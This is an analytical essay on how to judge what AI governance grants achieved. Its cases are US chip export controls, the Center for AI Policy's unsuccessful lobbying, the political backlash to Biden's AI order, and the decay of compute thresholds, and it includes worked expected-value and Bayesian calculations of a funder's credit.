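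Much of this disagreement is about which danger is greater. Someone who mainly fears a reckless or hostile Chinese developer, or expects American companies to use a lead well, will tend to support the controls. Someone who thinks the race itself is the danger will see the controls as a declaration of a race that gives China a reason to speed up its own AI development. Both can accept the same figures on Huawei and smuggling. Proof that Open Philanthropy's money helped cause the controls would only show them that the funder is responsible for more good or more harm, depending on their view of the policy.

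Supporters of export controls can disagree over details that change their effect. Heim pointed out that a cloud company can cut off a dangerous customer at any time, whereas a government has much more trouble controlling a chip that has left the country. By that reasoning, a Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia is easier to watch than one with its own chips in Shenzhen. The November rule makes such renting much harder. It could slow Chinese developers considerably because, according to reports cited by Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia has told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four countries in Southeast Asia. It could also push those developers towards smuggled chips and Huawei's, and no American company can cut off access to those.

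## The Center for AI Policy and proposals that were not adopted

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) spent two years asking Congress for a strong AI safety law and closed in mid-2025 without getting one. Volunteers started the Washington group in June 2023. In its launch post, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, the group promised to tell policymakers openly that it was making its proposals because of the risk of human extinction. Accounts of what AI governance funding has achieved rarely mention groups like this, but it is hard to judge the successes without considering them.

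### Two years in Washington

CAIP's main product was a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, which it published in April 2024. As Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, describes the bill, developers of the most advanced models would have to undergo private audits, and a small new federal office could block a release if it was not satisfied with the audit. Large data centres would have to meet minimum security standards and check who their customers were. Wholesalers would have to report sales of 100 or more AI chips in a quarter, and the government could step in if an AI system was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control.

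Biden's order included neither outside assessment nor a power to stop releases, and California dropped both between SB 1047 and SB 53. In April 2025, CAIP revised its bill to appeal to Republicans, shifting work from officials to private auditors. Green-Lowe estimated that the bill would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion a year.

With an average of about six full-time staff, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices and publicly endorsed about a dozen bills. It was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers. Three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their AI bills, such as one giving a safety office more power. None of the three bills passed, which Green-Lowe blames on an unusually unproductive Congress. In 2025 several offices invited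 CAIP to suggest additions to the annual defence and spending bills. It sent 15 proposals, but closed before Congress had finished either bill.

The edits are the best evidence that CAIP had influence, because an office that accepts new wording has done more than meet with CAIP. Green-Lowe does not name the offices because doing so would break Washington's norms, so outsiders cannot compare the drafts. Even if his account is accurate, the three bills whose text CAIP changed did not become law.

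Lightspeed Grants and private donors provided the group's first funding, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund later supported it. In 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour call. By May 2025 CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year for a staff of ten, had $150,000 in the bank, and had seen its funding fall by more than half. Green-Lowe appealed to the public for donations, but they did not cover the gap, and CAIP announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that it was winding down. By the end of his series of posts that summer, it had ceased operations, though he kept the corporation and the website.

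### Three researchers for every advocate

In the series *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe argued that CAIP's troubles were part of a wider mistake. He used the websites and LinkedIn pages of people working on AI governance in the United States to count the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He thinks there should be more advocates than researchers. A small field can spare few people for research, and a paper on compute thresholds changes nothing until someone drafts a bill, someone else takes it to politicians, and the politicians act.

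He lists eleven "orphaned" proposals that nobody had taken this far. In 2020, for example, GovAI suggested that AI companies promise to share any enormous profits, but five years later he knew of no draft clause that a company could put in its charter. He also found that congressional offices lacked basic facts. In December 2024, at least five offices he met with were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers.

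The count is rough, because he made quick judgments about whom to include and kept the list private. He left out CAIP's own staff of ten, who would lower the ratio to about 3.1 if they all counted as advocates. He also left out 64 researchers at three British organisations, who would raise it to 4.8. Crediting researchers with some part-time advocacy lowers the ratio to 2.8. None of these changes comes close to reversing the ratio, so the imbalance is probably real. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a later post that repeats the 3.6 figure, adds that only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI mentioned "takeover".

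But a headcount cannot show whether one more advocate would do more good than one more researcher. The export controls came largely from researchers who took jobs in government, and Green-Lowe's count excludes government employees. SB 1047 fits his argument better, since advocacy groups turned Wiener's outline into a full bill. One of his eleven orphaned proposals has also made progress. He wrote in 2025 that nobody had a detailed plan for an international hotline on AI incidents, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for them, though someone may have promoted the idea in the meantime.

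Green-Lowe's argument depends heavily on his belief that almost any AI safety law would be far better than the status quo. If he is right, more research into which law to pass adds little. Anyone who thinks a badly designed law could do serious harm has more reason to fund the research first. In the discussion of *Best practices already exist*, one commenter gives a reply that does not depend on Green-Lowe's belief, arguing that measures such as outside testing and incident reports produce information about how dangerous AI is, so adopting them is also a way to find out whether stricter rules are needed.

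### Why funders declined

Green-Lowe suspected that funders preferred research because most of their staff had been researchers. At five large AI safety funders, he counted the equivalent of 19 people with a research background and five with political experience. The staff's backgrounds might have affected funding decisions, but funders may equally have hired researchers because they already thought research was the better investment.

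Open Philanthropy gave him other reasons. CAIP was a 501(c)(4), an American non-profit that can lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction. Open Philanthropy told him that money for such groups was scarce, that it therefore set an "especially high bar", and that several other advocacy groups were now doing good work. It admired CAIP's policy drafting, but had "doubts about CAIP's political aptitudes" and found its lobbying record too weak. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, replied only that it had more promising options. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund thought political advocacy was unpromising in general, while another worried that CAIP did not clearly distinguish unreliable AI from AI that might kill everyone.

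A former CAIP employee later accepted part of this criticism. The employee said that CAIP hired too quickly and put people in jobs that did not suit them, and that disagreements about direction contributed to the early departure of two founding members. The employee also estimated that less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to direct advocacy, though the figure could be anywhere from 1% to 15%. CAIP may therefore have been a middling candidate for very limited funding. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund some advocacy, since it recommended a significant grant to another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation.

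Some readers of Green-Lowe's appeal suspected that donors with stakes in AI companies avoid groups that might slow those companies down. That is possible, but Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had helped fund CAIP.

Green-Lowe's most reasonable complaint is that nobody told him what would count as success. He asked how many bills Open Philanthropy thought CAIP should have edited for $2 million, and wrote that he might have turned the job down if he had known the answer in 2023. One grantmaker objected that groups would game any target, for instance by booking hundreds of pointless meetings. That is a good reason not to count meetings, but a funder could still have named a few results that are harder to fake.

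### What zero enacted bills can show

CAIP's failure to get a law enacted is only weak evidence that it did poor work. Policy on most of the issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed had not changed after four years, and CAIP had only two. Suppose an excellent group had a 5% chance of getting something like the Responsible AI Act through Congress in that time, and a poor one had a 1% chance. The excellent group would still fail 95% of the time and the poor one 99% of the time, so failure barely helps us tell them apart.

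Green-Lowe did not expect to win quickly. CAIP planned to make its proposals familiar to congressional staff, so that Congress would have a serious bill ready after a "warning shot", meaning an AI disaster large enough to change politics but small enough to leave the government working. His precedents include the September 11 attacks, which led to the PATRIOT Act, and the 2008 financial crisis, which led to the Dodd-Frank Act. He thinks safety advocates wasted such a chance in spring 2023, when Congress was alarmed but they had no concrete bill to offer.

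This is a sensible strategy, and close to Steven Teles's advice to have a bullet ready. But a group preparing for a crisis can always explain its lack of results by saying that the crisis has not come, so a funder has to look for signs of readiness instead, such as whether senior staff call the group for advice. Green-Lowe reports that they did, though a funder would want to confirm this with the staff.

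Claude Mythos Preview was something like a warning shot in April 2026, about ten months after CAIP closed. By June the White House had ordered government review of advanced models before release, and in July Illinois passed a law requiring independent audits. CAIP had asked for both kinds of check. Its work may have been unnecessary, since governments acted without it. But if CAIP had survived, it might have helped secure a federal statute instead of another executive order. Green-Lowe distrusts executive orders, partly because he thinks Biden's backfired.

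A search of official texts for CAIP's ideas at the end of 2026 would therefore find two rough matches, both from after CAIP closed. RAND's Jeff Alstott and the sponsors of SB 1047 had also asked for much the same things. If CAIP were still raising money, it could easily have listed both matches as achievements in its annual report.

### Twenty proposals and one success

Grantees and funders have much more reason to publicise their successes than their failures. Scott Alexander's list has 11 achievements on AI and no failed bills. CAIP's record is public in such detail largely because its director had to ask strangers for money.

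Suppose a group makes 20 proposals, and each has a 10% chance of adoption whatever the group does. The chance that governments adopt at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If the group's influence raises each proposal's chance to 15%, that figure rises to about 96%. At least one adoption is therefore only about 1.09 times as likely with this influence as without it, so a single success is weak evidence that the group had influence.

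An evaluator who knows the whole record can learn much more:

| What the evaluator knows | Chance without influence | Chance with influence | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the proposals was adopted | 88% | 96% | Influence, by 1.09 to 1 |
| None of the 20 was adopted | 12% | 4% | No influence, by 3.1 to 1 |
| Exactly one of the 20 was adopted | 27% | 14% | No influence, by 2 to 1 |
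| Exactly five of the 20 were adopted | 3% | 10% | Influence, by 3.2 to 1 |

In the third row, one success in 20 proposals is a poor result, because a group with this much influence should average three and a group with none should average two. Yet if the group announces its success and leaves out the 19 failures, the record looks like mild evidence in its favour. The same is true if 20 groups make one proposal each and only the successful group announces its result.

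The second row does not apply to CAIP's model bill, which was a single proposal with very poor odds. The figures also assume that proposals succeed or fail independently, but proposals to the same Congress tend to succeed or fail together. Five successes in a busy year are therefore weaker evidence than the table suggests.

### What a full record would contain

To use the lower rows of the table, an evaluator needs a record that the group started before it knew the results. For each proposal, the record should give:

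- its exact wording and date, including proposals the group later dropped
- what would count as adoption, so that nobody can later claim a match because a law merely covers the same subject
- the estimated chance of adoption without the group, preferably from an outsider, and who else was promoting the idea
- what the group did for it, and roughly what that cost
- what had happened to it after, say, two, five and ten years, including any repeal.

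CAIP's record would have around 30 entries, made up of the model bill, the three sets of edits, the 15 additions to the defence and spending bills, and the dozen or so endorsements. The endorsements belong in a separate column because other people wrote those bills. CAIP could have given dated drafts of the confidential edits to an evaluator who agreed not to name the offices.

Funders could keep a similar record of the applicants they turn down. If governments adopt rejected groups' proposals about as often as those of funded groups, the grants may be making little difference. The comparison is imperfect because funders try to pick the groups most likely to succeed, but it would take little effort because they already have the applications.

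## When an adopted policy may do harm

Even a complete record of a group's proposals would count a harmful law as a success. Critics often say that a policy "backfired", but they may mean quite different things:

- The policy achieved nothing. A reporting duty that applies to no dangerous model wastes the grant and some officials' time, but leaves the world much as it was.
- Its side effects outweighed its benefit. US chip controls would fail in this way if they helped China's chip industry more than they slowed its AI developers.
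- It lowered the chance of a better policy later. A weak federal law might be a slight improvement by itself and still do harm by overriding stronger state laws.

Evaluators can easily miss the last kind of harm, in which a weak law keeps a stronger one from passing. Suppose a weak law is worth 10 units, and a strong law worth 100 units has a 30% chance of passing in the next few years. If the weak law cuts that chance to 15%, it gains 10 units but causes an expected loss of 15, so it would have been better for the weak law to fail. If it cuts the chance only to 25%, the expected loss is 5 units, and the weak law produces a net gain of 5.

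### Did Biden's order turn Republicans against AI safety?

A commenter on Green-Lowe's 2025 posts argued that safety advocates had taken technocratic proposals to the Biden administration, which was then in power. The commenter said this "sort of worked", but that it created lasting Republican opposition to a fairly neutral issue simply because the Biden administration had begun to carry out the proposals.

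Green-Lowe agreed that pushing for the order had been careless. An executive order needs no votes from the other party, and he had long urged advocates to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties. He also thought the order achieved too little to justify the risk. Under it, a company could report that its model seemed dangerous and still release it. Serious protection would have needed further policies, and he thought going around Congress made those harder to pass.

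Another commenter thought the order was worthwhile because it drew attention to safety tests and made it more acceptable to regulate training as well as finished products. A company that has to report bad results also has a reason to avoid them. One reader thought Republicans only weakly opposed whatever Biden supported, and pointed out that some in Congress were already working on protection for AI whistleblowers. Green-Lowe's experience partly supports this, since the Republican staff he met in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to hear the Trump administration's position.

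A 2023 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who thought it unwise to give the administration's AI safety work much coverage because he expected Republicans to oppose it if it became prominent. A reader replied that the right was more likely to demand stricter rules, citing a Monmouth poll in which 31% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats were very worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

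Republican leaders reacted against Biden's AI order, which Trump revoked as soon as he returned to office. But in July 2025 nearly every Republican senator voted to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, and in June 2026 Trump ordered government review of advanced models before release, which Biden had not done. If the order caused a backlash among Republican leaders, the worst of it lasted about a year and a half.

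Democratic voters now seem more worried about AI than Republican voters. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought so in September 2026. Yet most Republicans still want rules. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive pollster Navigator Research, found that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation. A poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found 72% support in both parties for compulsory safety tests before release (Tech.co, *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*, 2026).

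Neither party has a clear advantage with voters on AI either. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a September 2026 New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge on handling AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage. In Labow's poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job, far more than preferred either one.

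The timing of the split also makes it less likely that the order caused it. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats had similar views of AI companies in 2024, after Biden had signed the order, and diverged over the next two years. Opinions of companies are only an indirect test, but trust in government follows a similar pattern. Pew Research Center (2025) found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively. Tech Brew (2025) gives the figures as 54% and 36%. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes the Democrats' greater doubt as a change from earlier surveys. People seem to trust the government more on AI when their own party runs it.

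Some of the remaining disagreement is about China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but many, especially Trump voters, also wanted to stay ahead of other countries. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump resisted slowing AI for the same reason. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it when the question mentioned losing the lead.

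The claim of lasting opposition therefore looks wrong, but temporary harm is quite plausible. An evaluator could attribute some of the delay to federal policy in 2025 to the order. That share should be modest, because an administration that disliked regulation in general might have done little about AI safety that year anyway.

### Opponents who organise

A campaign can also make later ones harder by provoking opposition from industry. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, worries that if even California could not enact a fairly modest safety law, legislators elsewhere might conclude that the case for one is weak. Green-Lowe replies that the opposition already existed and only becomes visible when a bill appears. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together had 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, most of whom would have had those jobs even if nobody had proposed a safety law. Green-Lowe thinks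 waiting would have postponed the fight without making it easier.

Leicht's worry has not come true yet, since New York and Illinois passed laws after the veto of SB 1047. But Green-Lowe's reply goes too far. The industry's new campaign group, Leading the Future, is a different kind of opponent from lobbyists already on staff, and the fight over SB 1047 probably sped up its creation. An evaluator should treat the opponents a campaign creates as a greater harm than those it brings out early.

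### False reassurance

Newsom warned in his veto message that SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest models. He was right that small models can be dangerous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug-design tool. When its users had it search for poisons instead of medicines, it proposed tens of thousands of molecules in less than six hours and predicted that some would be at least as deadly as known agents. A threshold of 10^26 operations would not catch a specialised model like this.

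But a gap in a law creates false reassurance only if somebody relaxes because of the law, and the public has not. Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who wanted more regulation rose six points, to 66%, between December 2025 and October 2026, while California's SB 53 took effect and Trump ordered reviews of new models. The Miami Herald reports a 2026 survey in which nearly two-thirds thought the government had done "too little". Most of these people have surely never heard of SB 53, so we can't tell from the polls how it affected those who have.

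Legislators matter more, because they decide whether to return to a subject. Illinois required independent audits ten months after California passed a law without them, so California's weaker law did not prevent stronger legislation elsewhere. The danger may be greater inside a government agency, where busy officials could come to assume that the models above a threshold are the dangerous ones.

### How a compute threshold goes out of date

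Such a list gets less accurate every year, partly because it grows too long. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) counted about 30 public models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Above 10^26 FLOP, they expected the number to rise from 2 to between 45 and 148. Many of these models would be well behind the frontier by then, but each would still take up a regulator's time.

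Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. If it included every model within a factor of ten of that run, it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year in their median forecast. The regulator's work would be more predictable, but a new model could fall outside the rules just because a rival developer had trained a much bigger one.

Better algorithms and data cause the opposite problem, because developers need less computation each year to reach the same ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that put the gain at two to six times a year. It gives the example of GPT-5, which beat GPT-4.5 on a range of tests although OpenAI had probably trained it with less computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between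 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher estimate.

The table applies these rates to a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Computation needed to match the model after two years | Would the EU's 10^25 threshold catch the new model? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |
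| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| 10 times | 1 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | No |

The rates are very uncertain. Epoch AI found published estimates of the yearly gain ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, partly because developers often do not disclose how much computation they used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured gain comes from using more computation. It attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the Transformer, a new network design, and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more in larger training runs. If that is right, small developers' gains from new methods are smaller than the headline rates, and thresholds go out of date more slowly.

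Epoch AI finds this argument plausible but far from settled, because it extends results from small experiments to training runs about 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also gives a lot of weight to better training data, which can help small developers a great deal. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with about 3% of the training computation.

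If AI training keeps getting more efficient, regulators will have to keep lowering their compute thresholds. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that people could eventually train catastrophically dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough, regulating AI through computing power would probably stop working altogether.

Training thresholds also don't count inference, the computation a model uses each time it works on a task. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) suggests a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference improves results about as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, even though its training compute falls below both the EU's threshold and California's.

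This has limits. Many techniques stop improving results beyond a certain amount of inference, though OpenAI showed o3 making use of 10,000 times as much as the smaller o1-mini. High inference also makes each use of the model expensive. If a developer gets a new ability by multiplying inference by 100, Ord calculates, it can run only 1% as many copies at once. A model that escapes the threshold this way could still be dangerous, but fewer people could afford to use it at full strength.

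Lawmakers could count inference as well, but they would be regulating how people use a model, which its developer cannot know in advance. Ord considers a lower threshold for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, though this would make the law more complicated. Heim and Koessler favour more research on "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation, but there is no agreed way to calculate it. They defend ordinary compute thresholds as one tool among many, to use alongside tests of what models can do.

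An outdated threshold is usually useless rather than harmful. Green-Lowe argues that even a law that becomes obsolete by 2032 is worth having if it prevents an engineered pandemic in 2028. This is a good argument as long as the law's burden shrinks along with its benefits. But Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests that the burden could grow, with more developers doing paperwork for ordinary models while dangerous ones are not covered. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that regulators have let definitions for other new technologies become useless or even counterproductive, and suggests reviewing thresholds at fixed intervals.

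### Rules that favour large companies

A fixed cost is a heavier burden for a small company. An audit that costs $1 million adds 0.1% to the cost of a $1 billion model and 10% to the cost of a $10 million one. Green-Lowe is right that a company able to spend a billion dollars on computing can afford the audit. But as training gets cheaper, smaller companies will exceed the same FLOP threshold. Lawmakers can exempt them with a revenue test like the one in SB 53.

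Large companies may also gain influence over the regulator and use it against competitors. Green-Lowe's example is the US government's closure of cheap "Chinatown" bus lines in 2012. A writer at *Reason* magazine blamed pressure from established carriers such as Greyhound, but safety officials had found that the cheap lines had seven times the normal rate of fatal accidents. Both accounts could be true, since a rule can save lives and also raise Greyhound's profits, so an evaluator should estimate both effects. CAIP's model bill was meant to limit this kind of influence by making the regulator publish every exception it granted and letting citizens formally challenge its decisions.

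### How sure can anyone be?

Muehlhauser used the term "sign uncertainty" for doubt about whether achieving a goal would be good or bad. Besides regulation, his examples included speeding up AI in general. Faster economic growth might make politics less of a struggle over who gets what, but it might also leave less time to make AI safe. Even for the governance work he thought had helped, he presumed that each piece had a very small effect, and that there was typically some doubt about whether that effect was good or bad. In April 2023 he wrote that much had changed and offered 12 policies he tentatively thought would help.

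Green-Lowe thinks that even "tentatively" was too weak by 2025. His proposed safeguards would make developers consult someone else, such as an auditor, an insurer or an employee with whistleblower protection, before releasing a billion-dollar model. Executives gain a lot from releasing a model early but bear little of the harm if it goes wrong, so he thinks a second opinion must be an improvement. He estimates that the rules would cost the industry about $1 billion a year. If they have a 0.1% chance of saving a billion lives, and each life is worth $1 million, the expected benefit is $1 trillion. He argues that anyone who still doubts such rules should name a specific drawback that could outweigh this benefit.

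That challenge is fair, and nobody has named such a cost for whistleblower protection. But the calculation only weighs money spent against a catastrophe avoided, so it assumes that the rules cannot make a catastrophe more likely. If a rule instead had a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster of the same size, perhaps by moving AI development to more careless companies, the trillion dollars would be a cost. An evaluator's confidence should therefore depend on the policy. Whistleblower protection has few plausible ways to cause a disaster, while chip controls might cause one by worsening a race with China.

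Philosophers discuss a more general version of this problem. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, and she turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman argues that because the effects of any act may spread for centuries, we have very little idea which acts have the best results overall.

Hilary Greaves replies in *Cluelessness* (2016) that we can ignore many such effects because they are as likely to be good as bad. Helping a stranger across the road could lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so could leaving them there. She is more troubled by "complex cluelessness", in which we have specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects but no clear way to weigh them. Muehlhauser's question about tighter regulation is an example. Andreas Mogensen argues in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) that if the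 evidence supports only a wide range of probabilities, we may not even be able to say which of two charities does more good.

Joanna Burch-Brown is more hopeful in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), arguing that we can have good evidence that some patterns of action tend to turn out better than others, even if we can't trace the effects of a single act. By that reasoning, the record of outside safety checks in aviation or medicine is relevant to AI, though AI may be different enough to weaken the comparison. Cluelessness also doesn't justify doing nothing, because the long-run effects of leaving AI unregulated are just as hard to predict. Funders have to choose, and if they state a rough probability, others can at least see what they are assuming.

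### What doubt about the sign costs

Suppose a policy does a certain amount of good with probability p, and otherwise does an equal amount of harm. Its expected value is:

p × size − (1 − p) × size = (2p − 1) × size

A funder who is 70% sure that a policy will help should therefore count only 40% of its full benefit, and a funder who is 50% sure should count none of it.

If the harm is k times as large as the benefit, the expected value is p − k(1 − p) times the benefit, and the policy breaks even when p = k ÷ (1 + k). The table gives the expected value of a policy that would do 100 units of good if it worked.

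| Chance that the policy helps (p) | Harm half as large as the benefit | Equal harm | Harm twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85 | 80 | 70 |
| 70% | 55 | 40 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 0 | −50 |
| 40% | 10 | −20 | −80 |

At a 70% chance of a good result, the policy is worth 55 units if the possible harm is a modest compliance cost half the size of the benefit, but only 10 if the harm is twice the benefit. These figures leave out the chance that the policy does nothing. If that chance is 50%, and p is the chance of a good result when the policy has any effect, every figure in the table halves.

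The expected value of a grant to promote a policy is the policy's expected value multiplied by the increase in its chance of adoption. A policy with a 40% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 60% chance of doing 100 units of harm has an expected value of −20 units. A grant to a lobbying group that raises the chance of adoption by 10 percentage points is therefore worth −2 units, while a grant to a more effective group that raises it by 30 points is worth −6. The funder would do less expected harm by backing the weaker group, but an evaluator who counted adoptions would prefer the stronger one.

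The same arithmetic can limit how long to study a policy before promoting it. With p at 70% and equal harm, promoting a 100-unit policy now is worth 40 units if the campaign succeeds. If perfect research first revealed whether the policy helps, the funder would promote it only if it does, which is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70 units. Waiting is therefore better only if the delay loses less than 30 of those 70 units, or about 43%. Real research is never perfect, so the acceptable loss is smaller. Green-Lowe believes that advocates have very little time before AI companies become too powerful to regulate. If he is right, even a fairly short delay could lose more than that.

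## How much an adopted policy should change the estimate of a grant

The five cases differ on all four questions that a funder has to answer about an adopted policy.

| Case | Adoption | Evidence that funded groups caused it | Durability | Agreement that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold in Biden's order | Binding, but only a duty to report | Strong for some of the wording, moderate for the duty itself | Revoked after 448 days, though state laws use the same number | Mixed, because some safety advocates think it cost them Republican support |
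| EU rules for general-purpose models | Binding law in 27 countries, with fines | Weak for the threshold, better for the code of practice | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 | Mixed, because nobody has measured the protection |
| SB 1047 and its successors | Vetoed, then enacted in part by three states | Strong for the bill's text, moderate for the later laws | In force in California, but open to federal preemption | Fairly high for disclosure, low for the ban on risky releases |
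| Chip export controls | Binding federal rules | Strong for former CSET staff, weak for the grants to CSET | Four years, with several reversals | Low, even among people worried about AI |
| Center for AI Policy | Nothing enacted | Only the group's own account of its edits | Nothing to last | No policy to judge |

The policies most clearly linked to a funder are not the ones with the clearest benefits. Both sides agree that the Center for AI Safety helped write SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it. Former CSET staff pushed for the chip controls, but people worried about AI disagree more about those controls than about any other policy here. The EU's rules are the broadest of the five and took effect on schedule, but no document connects their threshold to a grantee.

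Five well-known cases are too few to establish a rule, but we have reason to expect this pattern. A policy that almost everyone likes usually has many backers and would probably pass without any one of them, so each backer deserves little credit. A funder earns a large share of the credit mainly by supporting something that others won't, often because they doubt it would help. The exceptions, which are especially valuable to a funder, are good policies that few people oppose and few have thought of.

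A funder may use an adopted policy to estimate what a past grant achieved or to decide whether to give the grantee more money, and these two uses need separate calculations.

### What the past grant achieved

If the adopted policy is an executive order much like Biden's, a naive evaluator credits the grant with everything the order would have achieved if it had lasted ten years and worked as intended. The table shows how to correct this figure in three steps, using assumed inputs.

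| Input | Value | Meaning | Share of the naive credit left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.30 | Chance that the order needed the grant | 30% |
| Durability | 0.12 | About 15 months in force out of an expected ten years | 3.6% |
| Sign | 0.40 | 70% chance of helping, 30% chance of equal harm | 1.4% |

The naive figure is therefore about 70 times too high, but the grant may still have been a good one. If the order would have been worth $1 billion over ten years, 1.4% of that is about $14 million. This is slightly less than the $16 million RAND received from Open Philanthropy in 2023, but that money also paid for a lot of other work. If a quarter of it went towards the order, the return would be more than three to one.

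Durability lowers the result the most, since setting it to 1 and leaving the rest alone would multiply the result by about eight, compared with 3.3 for credit and 2.5 for sign. But the evaluator can look up how long an order lasted, so the other two inputs deserve more of her time. Varying credit from 0.10 to 0.50 raises the result from 0.5% to 2.4%. The result doubles to 2.9% if the chance that the order helped is 90%, and falls to zero if that chance is 50%.

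Multiplying by durability also assumes that any harm ended with the order, which may be wrong. Any hostility that the order had caused among Republicans did not end when Trump's revocation ended the reporting duty. With a 70% chance of 15 months of benefit and a 30% chance of three years of harm at the same yearly rate, the expected value is slightly below zero (0.7 × 1.25 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.025 years' worth of benefit). An evaluator who suspects a backlash should therefore estimate its length separately.

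Successor policies raise the figure. Suppose state laws provide half of the order's yearly benefit for the last 7.8 of the ten years, starting in January 2026, and the order was responsible for a fifth of that benefit. This adds about 0.8 years (7.8 × 0.5 × 0.2) to the 1.2 years that the order was in force. Durability rises from 0.12 to 0.20, and the share left rises from 1.4% to 2.4%. Evaluators of the SB 1047 campaign will want to credit it with the same state laws, so a funder that supported both has to avoid counting them twice.

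### Whether to fund the group again

Repeal matters less for this decision, because a group can do excellent work on an order that is repealed after the next election. A funder might still reasonably ask why the group had no plan for that. Adoption is evidence of the group's ability only to the extent that effective groups get their proposals adopted more often than ineffective ones.

Say that a proposal has a 50% chance of adoption if the grantee is effective and a 35% chance if it is not, and that the funder starts out 50% sure that the grantee is effective. After the adoption, the funder's belief should be:

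(0.50 × 0.50) ÷ (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.35) = 0.25 ÷ 0.425 = 59%

The adoption raises the belief by only nine percentage points, though it may be the best news in the grantee's annual report. If the proposal had failed, the belief would have dropped to 43%. One success and one failure together give 52%, and three successes in a row give only 74%, even if the proposals succeed or fail independently. A funder that renews a grant because of a single adoption must have been close to renewing it anyway. Dated drafts or a candid official's account can provide much stronger evidence.

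The credit of 0.30 in the first calculation comes from the same odds of 50% and 35%, so it applies only if the grantee was effective. A funder that is 59% sure of this should use an expected credit of 0.18, which reduces the share left from 1.4% to 0.8%.

"Effective" here means good at getting proposals adopted. A funder still has to ask what the group will propose next.

### GiveWell's estimate for Nepal

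GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, mostly assesses programmes that researchers can test in trials, such as malaria nets, but it has also published a detailed estimate for a policy grant. In August 2017 it recommended $1.3 million for a group that identifies the pesticides most often involved in suicides and urges governments to ban them. GiveWell's *Considering policy advocacy organizations* (2018) describes this as a different type of programme from those it had funded before.

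Nepal banned two such pesticides in February 2019. In GiveWell's *Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention*, published in 2021, staff estimated that the grant had done about 44 times as much good per dollar as giving cash to poor households. The main inputs were:

- **Deaths:** the two pesticides accounted for around 700 suicides a year, according to data that the centre had collected.
- **Effect of the bans:** GiveWell assumed that people would turn to other pesticides, which are about 80% less likely to kill. After further discounts, it expected about 380 fewer deaths a year.
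- **Credit:** GiveWell was 95% confident that Nepal would not have banned either product without the centre.
- **Duration:** GiveWell counted nine years of benefit, on the assumption that similar bans would have come about nine years later anyway.

A rough calculation is 380 × 9 × 0.95, or about 3,250 deaths prevented, at $400 each. That is less than a tenth of the $5,000 per death that Scott Alexander cited for malaria charities.

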